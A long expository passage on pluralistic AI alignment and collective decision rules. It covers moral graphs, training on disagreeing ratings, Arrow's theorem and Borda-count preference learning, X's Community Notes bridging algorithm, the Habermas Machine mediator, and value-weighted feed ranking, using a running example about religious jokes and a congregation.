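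To build the graph, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond to a difficult question. If someone answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks what they paid attention to in similar choices of their own, then writes a card listing these things. Next, GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one card's value to another's, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. Becoming wiser here means that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with other values, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. If a majority says the person became wiser, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.

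PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, then finds the values with the most support. It passes support along the arrows. If people consider A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also counts toward D, even if nobody compared D with B.

In a trial, 500 Americans considered three questions, including one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. They produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, and half of the participants finished within 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89 percent agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion themselves, rose to the top as more people took part, but it did not rise when the researchers simply counted votes. This suggests that the graph can reflect relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though it is only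 one example.

The participants' satisfaction doesn't show that the graph contains good values. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They also hadn't tested whether users prefer a model trained on the graph. When the arrows form a circle, so that each value counts as wiser than the one before, the method can't identify the wisest one. The trial produced only one small circle, but all the participants lived in one country.

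For religious doubt, the graph might have an arrow from "open exchange" to "safe exploration", a value that involves attending to whether a listener has power over the person asking. That would support the instruction and extend it to the cousin. But one participant's criterion for the abortion question was helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. For the doubter, that could mean a referral to the elders of the congregation. The graph records what most participants consider wise and has no way to record one user's refusal.

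### Keeping raters' disagreements

Developers often reduce several people's ratings of an answer to a single label before training a model. Suppose five people rate how acceptable it is to send the question to the asker's congregation, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fine), and their ratings are 1, 2, 5, 5 and 5. A majority vote gives a label of 5 and an average gives 3.6, or 4 after rounding, but only the full set of ratings shows that two people object.

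If the asker gave the 1, the instruction is recorded only as one low rating. In 2022, Davani et al. and Gordon et al. published models that predict how individual raters would judge a case. Such a model could learn that this asker objects, while a model trained on all the ratings without the raters' identities can learn only that some people object.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presented at AAAI, a leading AI conference, tested whether keeping all the ratings improves a model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers for toxicity and four other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed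 in about 85 percent of cases.

The researchers then made five versions of the toxicity data and used each to fine-tune seven language models. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' outputs. The table gives the average change from before fine-tuning.

| How the training data handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
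| Used the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 53 percent more than the 0.158 reduction from majority voting. When the researchers kept every rating but simplified the five-point scale to two options, the reduction fell to 0.198.

Ali and colleagues plausibly conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every rating, and an average doesn't show whether anyone objected, let alone who. The advantage over majority voting may come mostly from preserving the strength of people's judgments. The amount of data could also matter, because raters agreed completely on only about 15 percent of the answers, or roughly 260, whereas the full data had 5,475 toxicity ratings. The main text mentions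 equalising the number of ratings when comparing demographic groups, but not in this comparison.

The study also measured success by one standard, GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores. These agreed with human experts' scores 85 percent of the time, but the participants themselves disagreed about what was toxic. Men, for instance, rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. A lower score therefore means the models moved towards GPT-4o-mini's standard, which some participants may not share. Each fine-tuned model also still behaves the same way for everybody, however many opinions went into it. The result is a good reason not to use majority voting by default, but it doesn't show that a model trained this way serves minorities better.

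### Comparing the records

| Form | What it loses | Who can read and correct it | Context | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with distances | How and why people differ | Users can correct fields, but few can follow the distances | Only if the app changes the weights | Goes out of date as people change |
| Fixed inventory | Specific requests | Users can retake the questionnaire, but researchers choose the categories | Very little | Scores need renewing, and categories rarely change |
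| List for a situation | How much each item matters | Anyone can read it and suggest changes | A new list for each situation | The model keeps the outlook of its training data |
| If-then norm | The purpose | Users can, if the platform explains it in plain language | Only conditions that somebody foresaw | Stays the same until somebody changes it |
| Written policy | Certainty about how it will apply | Anyone who reads the language | Handles new cases, but not always predictably | Its effect can change with the model that reads it |
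| Moral graph | Individual refusals and values with little support | Anyone can read the cards, but changing an arrow takes more votes | Each arrow applies to one context | Needs new participants |
| Individual ratings | The reasons | Almost nobody can read the trained model | Mostly cases similar to the rated ones | Keeps old opinions until somebody collects new ones |

If the operator replaces the language model, the same written policy may lead to different decisions. Reading the policy won't reveal the change, so the operator should save a set of test cases and run them again after every change of model.

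A platform can combine several forms, as WeNet did with rules that referred to fields in its profiles. For the instruction about the congregation, a rule should override the other forms, because the asker has made a clear decision and nobody can take back a question once the wrong person has read it. The looser forms can help with cases the rule misses. For example, the platform could use a language model to identify the cousin, then check with the student whether to exclude relatives as well.

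### Whether values can be written down at all

Some critics would say that all seven forms are flawed because values depend on context and judgment that no record can capture. Helm and colleagues note that contemporary ethicists warn against forcing a messy social world into either-or categories, and they accept that automation makes this hard to avoid.

The words in a record can also mean different things to the person and the machine. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. It shows that software inferring people's values from their behaviour can make systematic mistakes if it ignores those concepts. The word "congregation" in the instruction is an example. A Hindu student may use it for the families who see each other at the temple, but many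 temples have no formal membership, and at those a rule that looked for registered members would find nobody to exclude.

Another problem with using numbers is that values may not be comparable on a common scale, which Sierra and colleagues concede their approach assumes. A pluralist like Berlin would say that scoring safety and belonging from −1 to 1 misrepresents both. This objection is weaker against rules and written policies, which can give one value priority over another in a particular case without measuring either.

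LaCroix doubts that encoding values is the right place to start, and thinks it is more productive to ask under what conditions AI systems become misaligned. This warning is useful because even a perfect record of the instruction won't protect the asker if the platform makes more money by sending questions to as many people as possible.

Helm and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that software contains values anyway, so designers should choose them consciously and make them visible. They accept that this requires compromises and will probably lead to mistakes. Their argument is convincing when the alternative is an unwritten choice. If the question reaches the congregation despite a written rule, the student can point to the rule and demand an explanation. Without a written rule, the student would have to show from the outside that the software tends to make such matches,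 which might take hundreds of test questions.

But this reply only supports records that people can read. A model trained on thousands of ratings also contains values, and they are almost as hard for a user to contest as an unwritten choice. The reply also doesn't show that software should decide every case. A human moderator could listen to the student's reasons, though no team of moderators could review every match on a large platform.

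People can also trust a written record too much. If a profile lists a student as "devout" and the student says this is wrong, a moderator may believe the profile over the student. One precaution is to store the student's own words next to the rule, so that whoever handles a complaint can see what the rule was for.

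## Settling conflicts among people who share one space

The student who wants to keep a question away from the congregation can have a personal rule, because it has little effect on other members. Jokes about religion are harder because some members enjoy them, others find them hurtful, and the software has to handle each joke somehow.

Suppose a community of 100 people can show these jokes, show them behind a notice that readers click through, or hide them. Sixty members enjoy the jokes, thirty are devout, and ten belong to a small religion that the jokes often target. Each member rates each option from 0 to 10. For simplicity, members of the same group give the same ratings.

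| Treatment | The 60 | The 30 | The 10 | Average over all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Show behind a notice | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Hide | 2 | 10 | 8 | 5.0 |

### Whether the group needs one decision

If each member can choose a personal setting, the sixty see the jokes and the other forty don't. Everyone gets their favourite treatment, and the average rating is 9.8, far higher than under any single treatment. An operator should therefore check whether members need a common decision before choosing how to make one.

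Personal settings work well in a feed, but a public noticeboard, a correction under a post and the default for newcomers each have to be the same for everyone. Threads fall in between, since a devout member who can't see a joke may still see twenty replies to it. The figure of 9.8 also assumes that members care only about what they see. If the jokes encourage people to harass the ten, hiding the jokes from them doesn't stop the harassment and makes its cause harder for them to notice.

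### Four rules and three outcomes

Suppose the jokes appear on a public board, so the community has to choose one way to handle them. An aggregation rule turns many people's differing judgments into one decision, and four common rules give three different answers here.

| Rule | Show | Notice | Hide | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, counting first choices | 60 | 0 | 40 | Show |
| Average rating | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.0 | Show |
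| Rating from the worst-off group | 0 | 3 | 2 | Notice |
| Product of the three groups' ratings | 0 | 126 | 160 | Hide |

Majority voting doesn't measure how much people care. Averaging the ratings does, but the strong enjoyment of sixty people can outweigh the strong dislike of ten. The third rule counts only the rating of whoever does worst under each treatment. Multiplying the ratings is meant as a compromise, because a very low rating from any group sharply reduces the product.

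The product has a serious flaw when each group counts as one unit, because whoever draws the groups can decide the outcome. Suppose the operator splits the sixty into two groups of thirty, perhaps by age, and nobody changes a rating. The products are now 0 for showing the jokes, 7 × 7 × 6 × 3 = 882 for the notice, and 2 × 2 × 10 × 8 = 320 for hiding them, so the notice wins.

Multiplying the ratings of all 100 individuals removes this problem, because splitting a group no longer changes the result. The notice then wins, with a typical rating (the hundredth root of the product) of about 6.1, compared with 3.7 for hiding. But a single member can now veto a treatment by rating it 0. The worst-off rule has a similar weakness if it is applied to individuals, since one person who rates the notice 0 would switch the decision to hiding.

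Exaggerated ratings can also distort the average. If the thirty devout members lower their rating for showing the jokes from 2 to 0, that option's average falls to 6.0 and the notice wins. If the sixty respond by rating the notice 0, showing the jokes wins again. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn about such exaggeration and question whether the strength of different people's preferences can be compared directly. People from different cultures may also use the scale differently, as they do in questionnaires.

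It helps to run several rules on the same ratings. The notice wins or comes a fairly close second under every rule here that uses the ratings, which makes it a reasonable compromise. It comes last only in the majority vote, because it is nobody's first choice.

### Arrow's theorem

Rankings avoid the problem of comparing scales, since they record only that a person prefers one treatment to another. But they have a limit of their own, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Suppose there are at least three options and we want a rule that turns people's rankings into a group ranking. Four requirements seem reasonable:

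- The rule gives a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four.

Majority voting between pairs of options fails the first. Suppose there are three equal groups. One prefers showing the jokes, then the notice, then hiding them. Another prefers the notice, then hiding, then showing. The last prefers hiding, then showing, then the notice, because it thinks a notice only advertises the jokes. Two-thirds of the members then prefer showing to the notice, two-thirds prefer the notice to hiding, and two-thirds prefer hiding to showing, so whatever the community chooses, a majority would prefer another option.

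This can't happen in the original example, because its members all treat the notice as a middle position between showing and hiding, and nobody ranks it last. Under that condition, majority votes between pairs of options give a consistent order. The theorem shows that no ranking rule is safe for every possible disagreement, so an operator needs to know what kind of disagreement the members have.

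### How training on pooled preferences counts votes

Many developers use an aggregation rule without choosing one. They pool people's comparisons of AI answers and train a model to give each answer a score. The usual formula links the scores of answers a and b to the probability that someone prefers a:

probability = e^score(a) ÷ (e^score(a) + e^score(b))

Training one model on everyone's comparisons would be harmless if people had the same preferences apart from random mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when people's preferences differ and the model has no information about who made each comparison. It proves that, with unlimited data spread evenly over all pairs, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting score that here means the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the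 others.

In the joke example, showing the jokes wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each other treatment, so its Borda count is 0.6. The notice wins 40 percent against showing and 60 percent against hiding, so its count is 0.5. Hiding wins 40 percent against each, so its count is 0.4. A model trained on these comparisons would learn to show the jokes.

Now suppose the developer adds a longer notice that everyone likes slightly less than the short one. The sixty prefer the long notice to hiding, and the other forty prefer it to showing. The short notice wins 40 percent of its comparisons with showing, 60 percent with hiding and all of those with the long notice, for an average of about 0.67. Showing still averages 0.6, so the model would learn to use the short notice, even though nobody changed their mind about the original treatments. The Borda count fails Arrow's third requirement,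 so the choice of which answers people compare can decide what a model learns.

Another problem is that each comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but may keep poorer students from learning how they could afford college. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from comparisons alone. People also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as they do under the ordinary Borda count.

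They propose training a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. A developer can then prefer answers that score well even near the bottom of their range. In the joke example, this cautious method would choose the notice if the estimates were perfect, because the notice's lowest rating is 3, compared with 2 for hiding the joke and 0 for showing it.

The researchers tested the method on data that mixed two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the scoring model with standard training scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.4 percent for the best cautious version. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. This is promising, but conflicts between cultures are more complex than a conflict between two labelling instructions.

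### Three kinds of pluralistic answer

A model can also avoid reducing everyone's views to one score. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) sets out a framework, now common in AI research, with three ways for a model's output to be pluralistic. The model can show a range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), adapt to a particular user or perspective (steerable pluralism), or match the distribution of views in a population (distributional pluralism).

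Suppose a member asks the community's AI whether it is acceptable to joke about religion. An Overton answer would explain why some people value the freedom to mock powerful institutions and why others see mockery of a faith as an attack on those who hold it. This suits advice and explanation, but a moderation system can't both hide and show a joke on the same board. In their survey of the field, *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026) point out that a badly chosen range of views can create false balance. Their formal definition counts an answer as reasonable if it reflects an interpretation that most of the population would agree on. Under that definition, the range could leave out the view of the ten members whose religion the jokes target.

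On a platform, steerable pluralism amounts to giving members their own settings, so it works only where they don't need a common decision.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey. Shetty and colleagues give the example that if 80 percent of a population oppose a cut in immigration, the model should answer "No" 80 percent of the time. If the same method were used to moderate jokes, the software would show 60 percent of them at random and hide the other 40 percent, so two people who posted the same joke could get different treatment. It would also never use the notice, because that is nobody's first choice, even though it is the treatment all three groups can best live with.

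Sorensen found that the usual training to follow instructions makes models worse at adapting to subjective judgments, producing varied answers, and matching how a population answers. A training method proposed in Sorensen's dissertation improved several of these abilities along with instruction-following. An operator who wants any of these three abilities should test for it separately, because a model that follows instructions well may still give everyone much the same answer.

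### How Community Notes finds agreement across camps

Bridging is an aggregation method that favours content or decisions supported by people who usually disagree. Its largest application is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system that also looks for agreement among people who normally disagree.

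X's software converts the ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and looks for the numbers that best predict them:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of rater u, which is high for someone who approves of almost everything.
- iₙ is the helpfulness of note n after allowing for viewpoints, and it largely decides whether X publishes the note.
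- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line of disagreement. If both have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if the signs differ, it lowers the rating.

The software infers who is on the left or right from the ratings alone, placing people who rate notes alike close together. X publishes a note when its helpfulness score, iₙ, is at least 0.40 and it passes further checks. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), one of these checks requires the note's position, fₙ, to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly partisan notes.

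The software chooses the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for μ, iᵤ and iₙ, and 0.03 for the positions. The first weight is five times the second, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's general helpfulness. The penalties also pull the estimates for notes with few ratings towards zero.

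Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and there are two camps at +1 and −1. Ignoring the penalties, if everyone in the +1 camp finds a note helpful and nobody in the −1 camp does, the note gets iₙ = 0 and fₙ = 0.5 (or −0.5 if the camps are reversed). X won't publish it, even if most raters are in the camp that likes it. If everyone in one camp finds a note helpful, about 80 percent of the other camp must agree before iₙ reaches 0.40.

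The same calculation works for the jokes if we treat the sixty as one camp and the remaining forty as the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two camps' average ratings are 1 and 0.15 for showing the jokes, 0.7 and 0.525 for the notice, and 0.2 and 0.95 for hiding them. The notice gets the highest bridging score, about 0.11, and the other two options get about 0.08, so all three are far below 0.40.

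A bridging rule with a threshold therefore needs a default for cases without enough agreement. On X, the default is to publish no note. Whoever sets the default decides the hardest disagreements. In the joke example, the sixty get their way if the default is to show the joke, and the forty get theirs if it is to hide it.

X adopted this formula on 28 February 2022. Until then, it had published a note if at least 84 percent of raters found it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the change. Contributors became less sharply divided into two camps, even those active in both periods, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 percent. Fewer notes received a final status under the new rule. Ten independent evaluators scored a sample of 160 notes, and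 those from after the change scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), though the difference could easily be due to chance. The study had no control group, so other changes at X may explain some of the results.

### Which notes fail to appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed notes up to March 2025 that called a post misleading. Only 11.97 percent became visible to the public. Raters rejected another 2.81 percent, and the remaining 85.22 percent never got enough ratings from people with different views to be decided either way.

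X published a smaller share of the notes on divisive subjects. Around the 2024 US presidential election, it published 6.9 percent of notes about the election, compared with 14.7 percent of all notes in the same period. The gaps were smaller but in the same direction for elections in Britain, France and Germany.

Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar pattern in 2.33 million notes with data up to June 2026:

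| Subject of the note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| All notes | 10.85% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Their keyword method sorted only about a fifth of the notes by subject, and religion was not one of the subjects. Some unpublished notes were probably wrong or unnecessary. But *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites earlier research in which most misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it, so the system also holds back many useful corrections.

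The model's single line of disagreement may be part of the problem. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that this line matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. Andreou and Sirivianos added a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions, and it improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, they found that X had published 71.5 percent of those least divisive on the second line but only 11.7 percent of the most divisive. Adding the second line would not by itself get the most divisive notes published, because their helpfulness scores (iₙ) were also low. But it would show that people at one end of the line found them helpful, which the present model can't record.

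Who draws the groups matters here too, as it did for the jokes. The software finds the camps itself, but its designers decided that it could divide people along only one line. The model may treat two people who vote for the same party but disagree about religion as alike, and their agreement on a note about a religious festival would then not count as bridging.

Small language communities have a different problem, a shortage of raters. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X published 7.76 percent of them. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 percent, slightly above the overall rate. Of the ten language groups, only Hindi remained below the overall rate, at 9.29 percent. For Greek at least, recruiting more raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

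Disagreement over a note can continue after it is published. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2 percent of 43,782 published notes later disappeared, and that notes on health or politics were more likely to. Once a note was visible, people who shared its author's views gave it more support, and people with opposing views rated it more negatively. Notes also arrive late. In early 2025, half of the notes published on X appeared more than 15 hours after the post, whereas Bertani and colleagues cite a half-life of about six hours for reposts.

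### Drafting a statement that people can accept

All these rules are ways to choose among existing options, but people can come up with a new option by talking to each other. For example, the community might decide to show jokes about religious institutions and put jokes about worshippers behind a notice.

Google DeepMind researchers built an AI mediator to help groups do this and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They reported their experiments, which had 5,734 participants, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Tessler and colleagues, who include several of its developers, describe the procedure:

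1. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting method combines the predicted rankings.
3. The members rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements, and the members rank these and make a final choice between the original winner and the revised one.

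A round took about 15 minutes. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. This is a modest advantage, since 50 percent would mean no preference. Disagreement fell in the groups with AI mediation but not in those that talked without a mediator. The results held in a further trial with people chosen to reflect the British population.

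Tessler and colleagues report that the AI's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. Written criticism lets a minority explain what is wrong with a draft, which it can't do by voting. But the AI outperformed human mediators only in clarity and in presenting the majority's view, not in including the minority's position.

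Critics mostly object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought discussion should be organised to produce consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy in reasoning together. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data, the target and the voting method each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The voting method can at least be inspected. Arrow's theorem applies to it because it uses rankings, and its designers could change it to give minorities more weight.

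A community that has to moderate jokes may accept Volpe's point and still need a decision. It could then publish the statement with the remaining objections, so that nobody mistakes acceptance of the statement for agreement.

The practical limits matter more for a large platform. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system gives participants no facts about the issue. A group that misunderstands a religion may therefore agree on the misunderstanding. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back, however fast the AI is. This makes the method better suited to writing a community's rule on jokes than to judging each joke. The experiments took place in Britain, and groups without a common language could be much harder to mediate.

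### Whether bridging favours bland content and silences minorities

Critics say that a system that rewards broad agreement will promote bland content and bury unpopular claims, including true ones. The evidence supports part of this criticism.

The system does favour uncontroversial subjects. Words such as "scam" and "giveaway" are typical of the published notes that divide people least. Warning people about fraud is useful, but a divided society needs more help with other problems. For similar reasons, Tech Policy Press's *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* questions whether consensus is a worthwhile aim in dealing with false information. It is less clear that bridging favours a bland style, since Andreou and Sirivianos didn't test wording or tone. A sharply written note with good sources might do as well as a mild one.

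If a minority forms one of the two camps, bridging gives it more power than a majority vote would. In the joke example, the forty could block any proposal that needed support from both sides. A minority spread across both camps has no such power. If the ten members of the small religion wrote a note saying that a popular joke repeats a false story about their rituals, half of each camp might find it helpful. The note would then get an iₙ of about 0, and the software would treat it like any other note that people don't find very helpful, even if it was true. A majority vote would do little better, since any vote on facts can reject a true claim that too few people support, but a high threshold makes the problem worse.

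X's incentives also appear to push minorities to conform. In September 2022, X introduced a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match the final decision on a note, and newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their estimated agreement with a note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received relatively fewer notes.

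Bertani and colleagues observed a similar movement towards the centre after the earlier change and interpreted it as a decline in polarisation. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether people became more open-minded or learned to guess the winning answer. Conformity is the more plausible explanation for the movement after September 2022, because X had started rewarding it and existing raters shifted more than newcomers. But this evidence counts against the reward, not the bridging formula, and X could keep the formula without the reward. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent after the model accounts for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their method predicted unseen ratings better than X's.

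Raters acting in bad faith are another threat to unpopular notes. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), if 5 to 20 percent of raters act strategically, they can suppress the helpful notes they target. Any rule that requires agreement from both sides gives each side a chance to block notes this way.

Bridging protects unpopular speech when a platform requires support from both camps before it hides a joke. But if corrections need the same support, bridging also protects whatever people already believe, including false stories about a small religion. An operator could use bridging to decide which jokes to hide and send factual complaints from the ten to reviewers who check sources instead of counting approval. Its response to threats against the ten should not depend on a vote.

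## Matching people and ranking posts by values

A public board needs one decision about a joke, but each member's feed can rank it differently. Ranking a post lower is milder than removing it because a post that drops from third place to sixtieth is still there, though few people will scroll that far. Matching software ranks people in the same way, sorting the possible readers of a question and sending it to those at the top. In both cases, a designer has to decide how values determine the ranking.

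### Scoring posts by values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, describe a method that sorts posts by the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. It starts with posts that X has already picked for a user's "For You" feed, and has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post with its images and links. For every value, it gives the post a score from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed).
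2. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A weight of 0 means that the value doesn't affect the order.
3. The software multiplies each score by its weight, adds the products and sorts the posts by their totals. Posts with equal totals stay in X's order.

With w for the weights and v for the scores, the total is:

total = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Suppose two users, Asha and Leo, could both see a joke about a priest who loses his place in a ceremony and a post about a family preparing for a festival. Three values are enough to show how their feeds differ.

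| | Tradition | Pleasure | Independent thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the joke | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Score of the festival post | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Asha's weights | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Leo's weights | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For Asha, the joke gets 0 + 1.25 + 0 = 1.25 and the festival post gets 6 + 0.5 + 0 = 6.5, so the festival post comes first. For Leo, the joke gets 0 + 5 + 1 = 6 and the festival post gets −3 + 2 + 0 = −1, so the joke comes first.

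The scale has no negative scores, which matters for religious content. A post demanding that all temples close contradicts tradition, but it scores 0 for tradition. If it expresses no pleasure either, its total for Asha is 0, the same as for a weather report. The two posts then stay in X's order, which probably puts the angrier one first. Asha can use the tradition setting to move festival posts up, but not to move attacks on tradition below neutral posts. A scale from −6 to 6 would let her do both.

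A weighted sum also can't express conditions. Leo might enjoy independent thought except when it mocks worshippers, and no single weight for independent thought can capture that. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest letting users describe what they want in their own words.

The researchers checked GPT-4o's scores against human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the mean human rating by 0.95 points on average, while a single rater's scores differed from the mean of the other raters by 1.07. This is accurate enough to rank posts roughly, though a devout reader may be offended by a post that most raters considered harmless fun. The researchers also warn that the model may overstate values prominent in Western countries.

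### Whether people recognise their own values

In the first of two experiments, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then compared pairs of 20-post feeds drawn from about 270 posts in their own X feed. One feed kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value the person had rated highly. Participants picked the feed with more of that value in 76.1 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

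Some values were much easier to recognise than others. The recognition rate was 89.7 percent for caring and 82.4 percent for tradition, but only 47.1 percent for not upsetting others. That last figure is uncertain because only 17 people judged feeds ranked by that value. A plausible reason for the low rate is that people often avoid upsetting others by not posting something, and a ranking can only move up what has been posted. This could be a serious weakness in communities that prize tact.

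In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, and could change one to five of them or all 19. They recognised their own feed in 72.6 percent of trials when they had changed one value and 61.5 percent when they had changed more than one. Among people who changed more than one, recognition did not fall significantly as the number of changed values rose.

These rates overstate how often people recognised the feed, because someone who sees no difference still guesses right half the time. If everyone either recognised the feed or guessed, a rate of 61.5 percent would mean that people recognised it in only 23 percent of trials (2 × 0.615 − 1). For one value, the figure would be about 45 percent. If an operator offers 19 sliders, many users will therefore probably be unsure what their settings have done. Showing them which values moved a post up or down might help.

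People may also recognise a feed without wanting to use it, and neither experiment measured whether they wanted to. Among the 47 people who could move all the sliders, the settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with answers to the values questionnaire. Some of this gap may be measurement error, but people may also want a feed that differs from their principles, as when a devout person uses X mainly for the jokes. A platform that sets someone's weights from a questionnaire should let them change those weights.

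All the participants in both experiments lived in the United States. Psychologists have tested Schwartz's theory in many countries, but the method also depends on the model's reading of posts and people's understanding of the sliders, and as a whole it hasn't been tested across cultures. Before offering it in Kerala, an operator could repeat the first experiment there with posts in Malayalam, paying particular attention to values that Americans found hard to recognise.

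### Stated values and clicks

Most feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies and other reactions. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured the values in the ordinary X feeds of those 47 people. For each value, they added up the posts' scores, counting posts near the top more heavily, so that the third post counted half as much as the first. Values focused on the individual averaged 4.14, compared with 1.55 for values focused on other people or society. Pleasure scored highest, at 8.86, followed by novelty at 7.13.

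This fits the common complaint that engagement ranking favours personal enjoyment over concern for others, but it doesn't show that the ranking caused the difference, since people may post more about fun than about duty. The researchers also found almost no correlation between X's order and the order that users' weights produced. They take this as a sign that X's ranking doesn't reflect what users want, but a random shuffle would also have little correlation with X's order.

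*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the ranking itself. The researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared each person's "For You" feed with posts from the accounts they followed (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. People react more to posts they disagree with, and the software responds to an angry reply by showing them more such posts. The effect was stronger for Democrats, for unclear reasons (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

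X may have reduced the problem since then. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, as saying that X now gives friends' posts a large boost when it predicts replies, and that this has greatly reduced provocative content. Even if he is right, the same problem can occur on any platform that counts replies without distinguishing anger from interest.

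Stated values seem a better guide than clicks. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, clearly distinguished the posts that attract engagement from those that an ideal feed should put first. But when stating their values, people may describe the person they would like to be or the person their family expects. The student who doubts religion might set tradition to 1 and then read every post about losing one's faith. A feed ranked only by the stated value could bury the posts this student most needs. The student's clicks would reveal the interest but also create a record of it.

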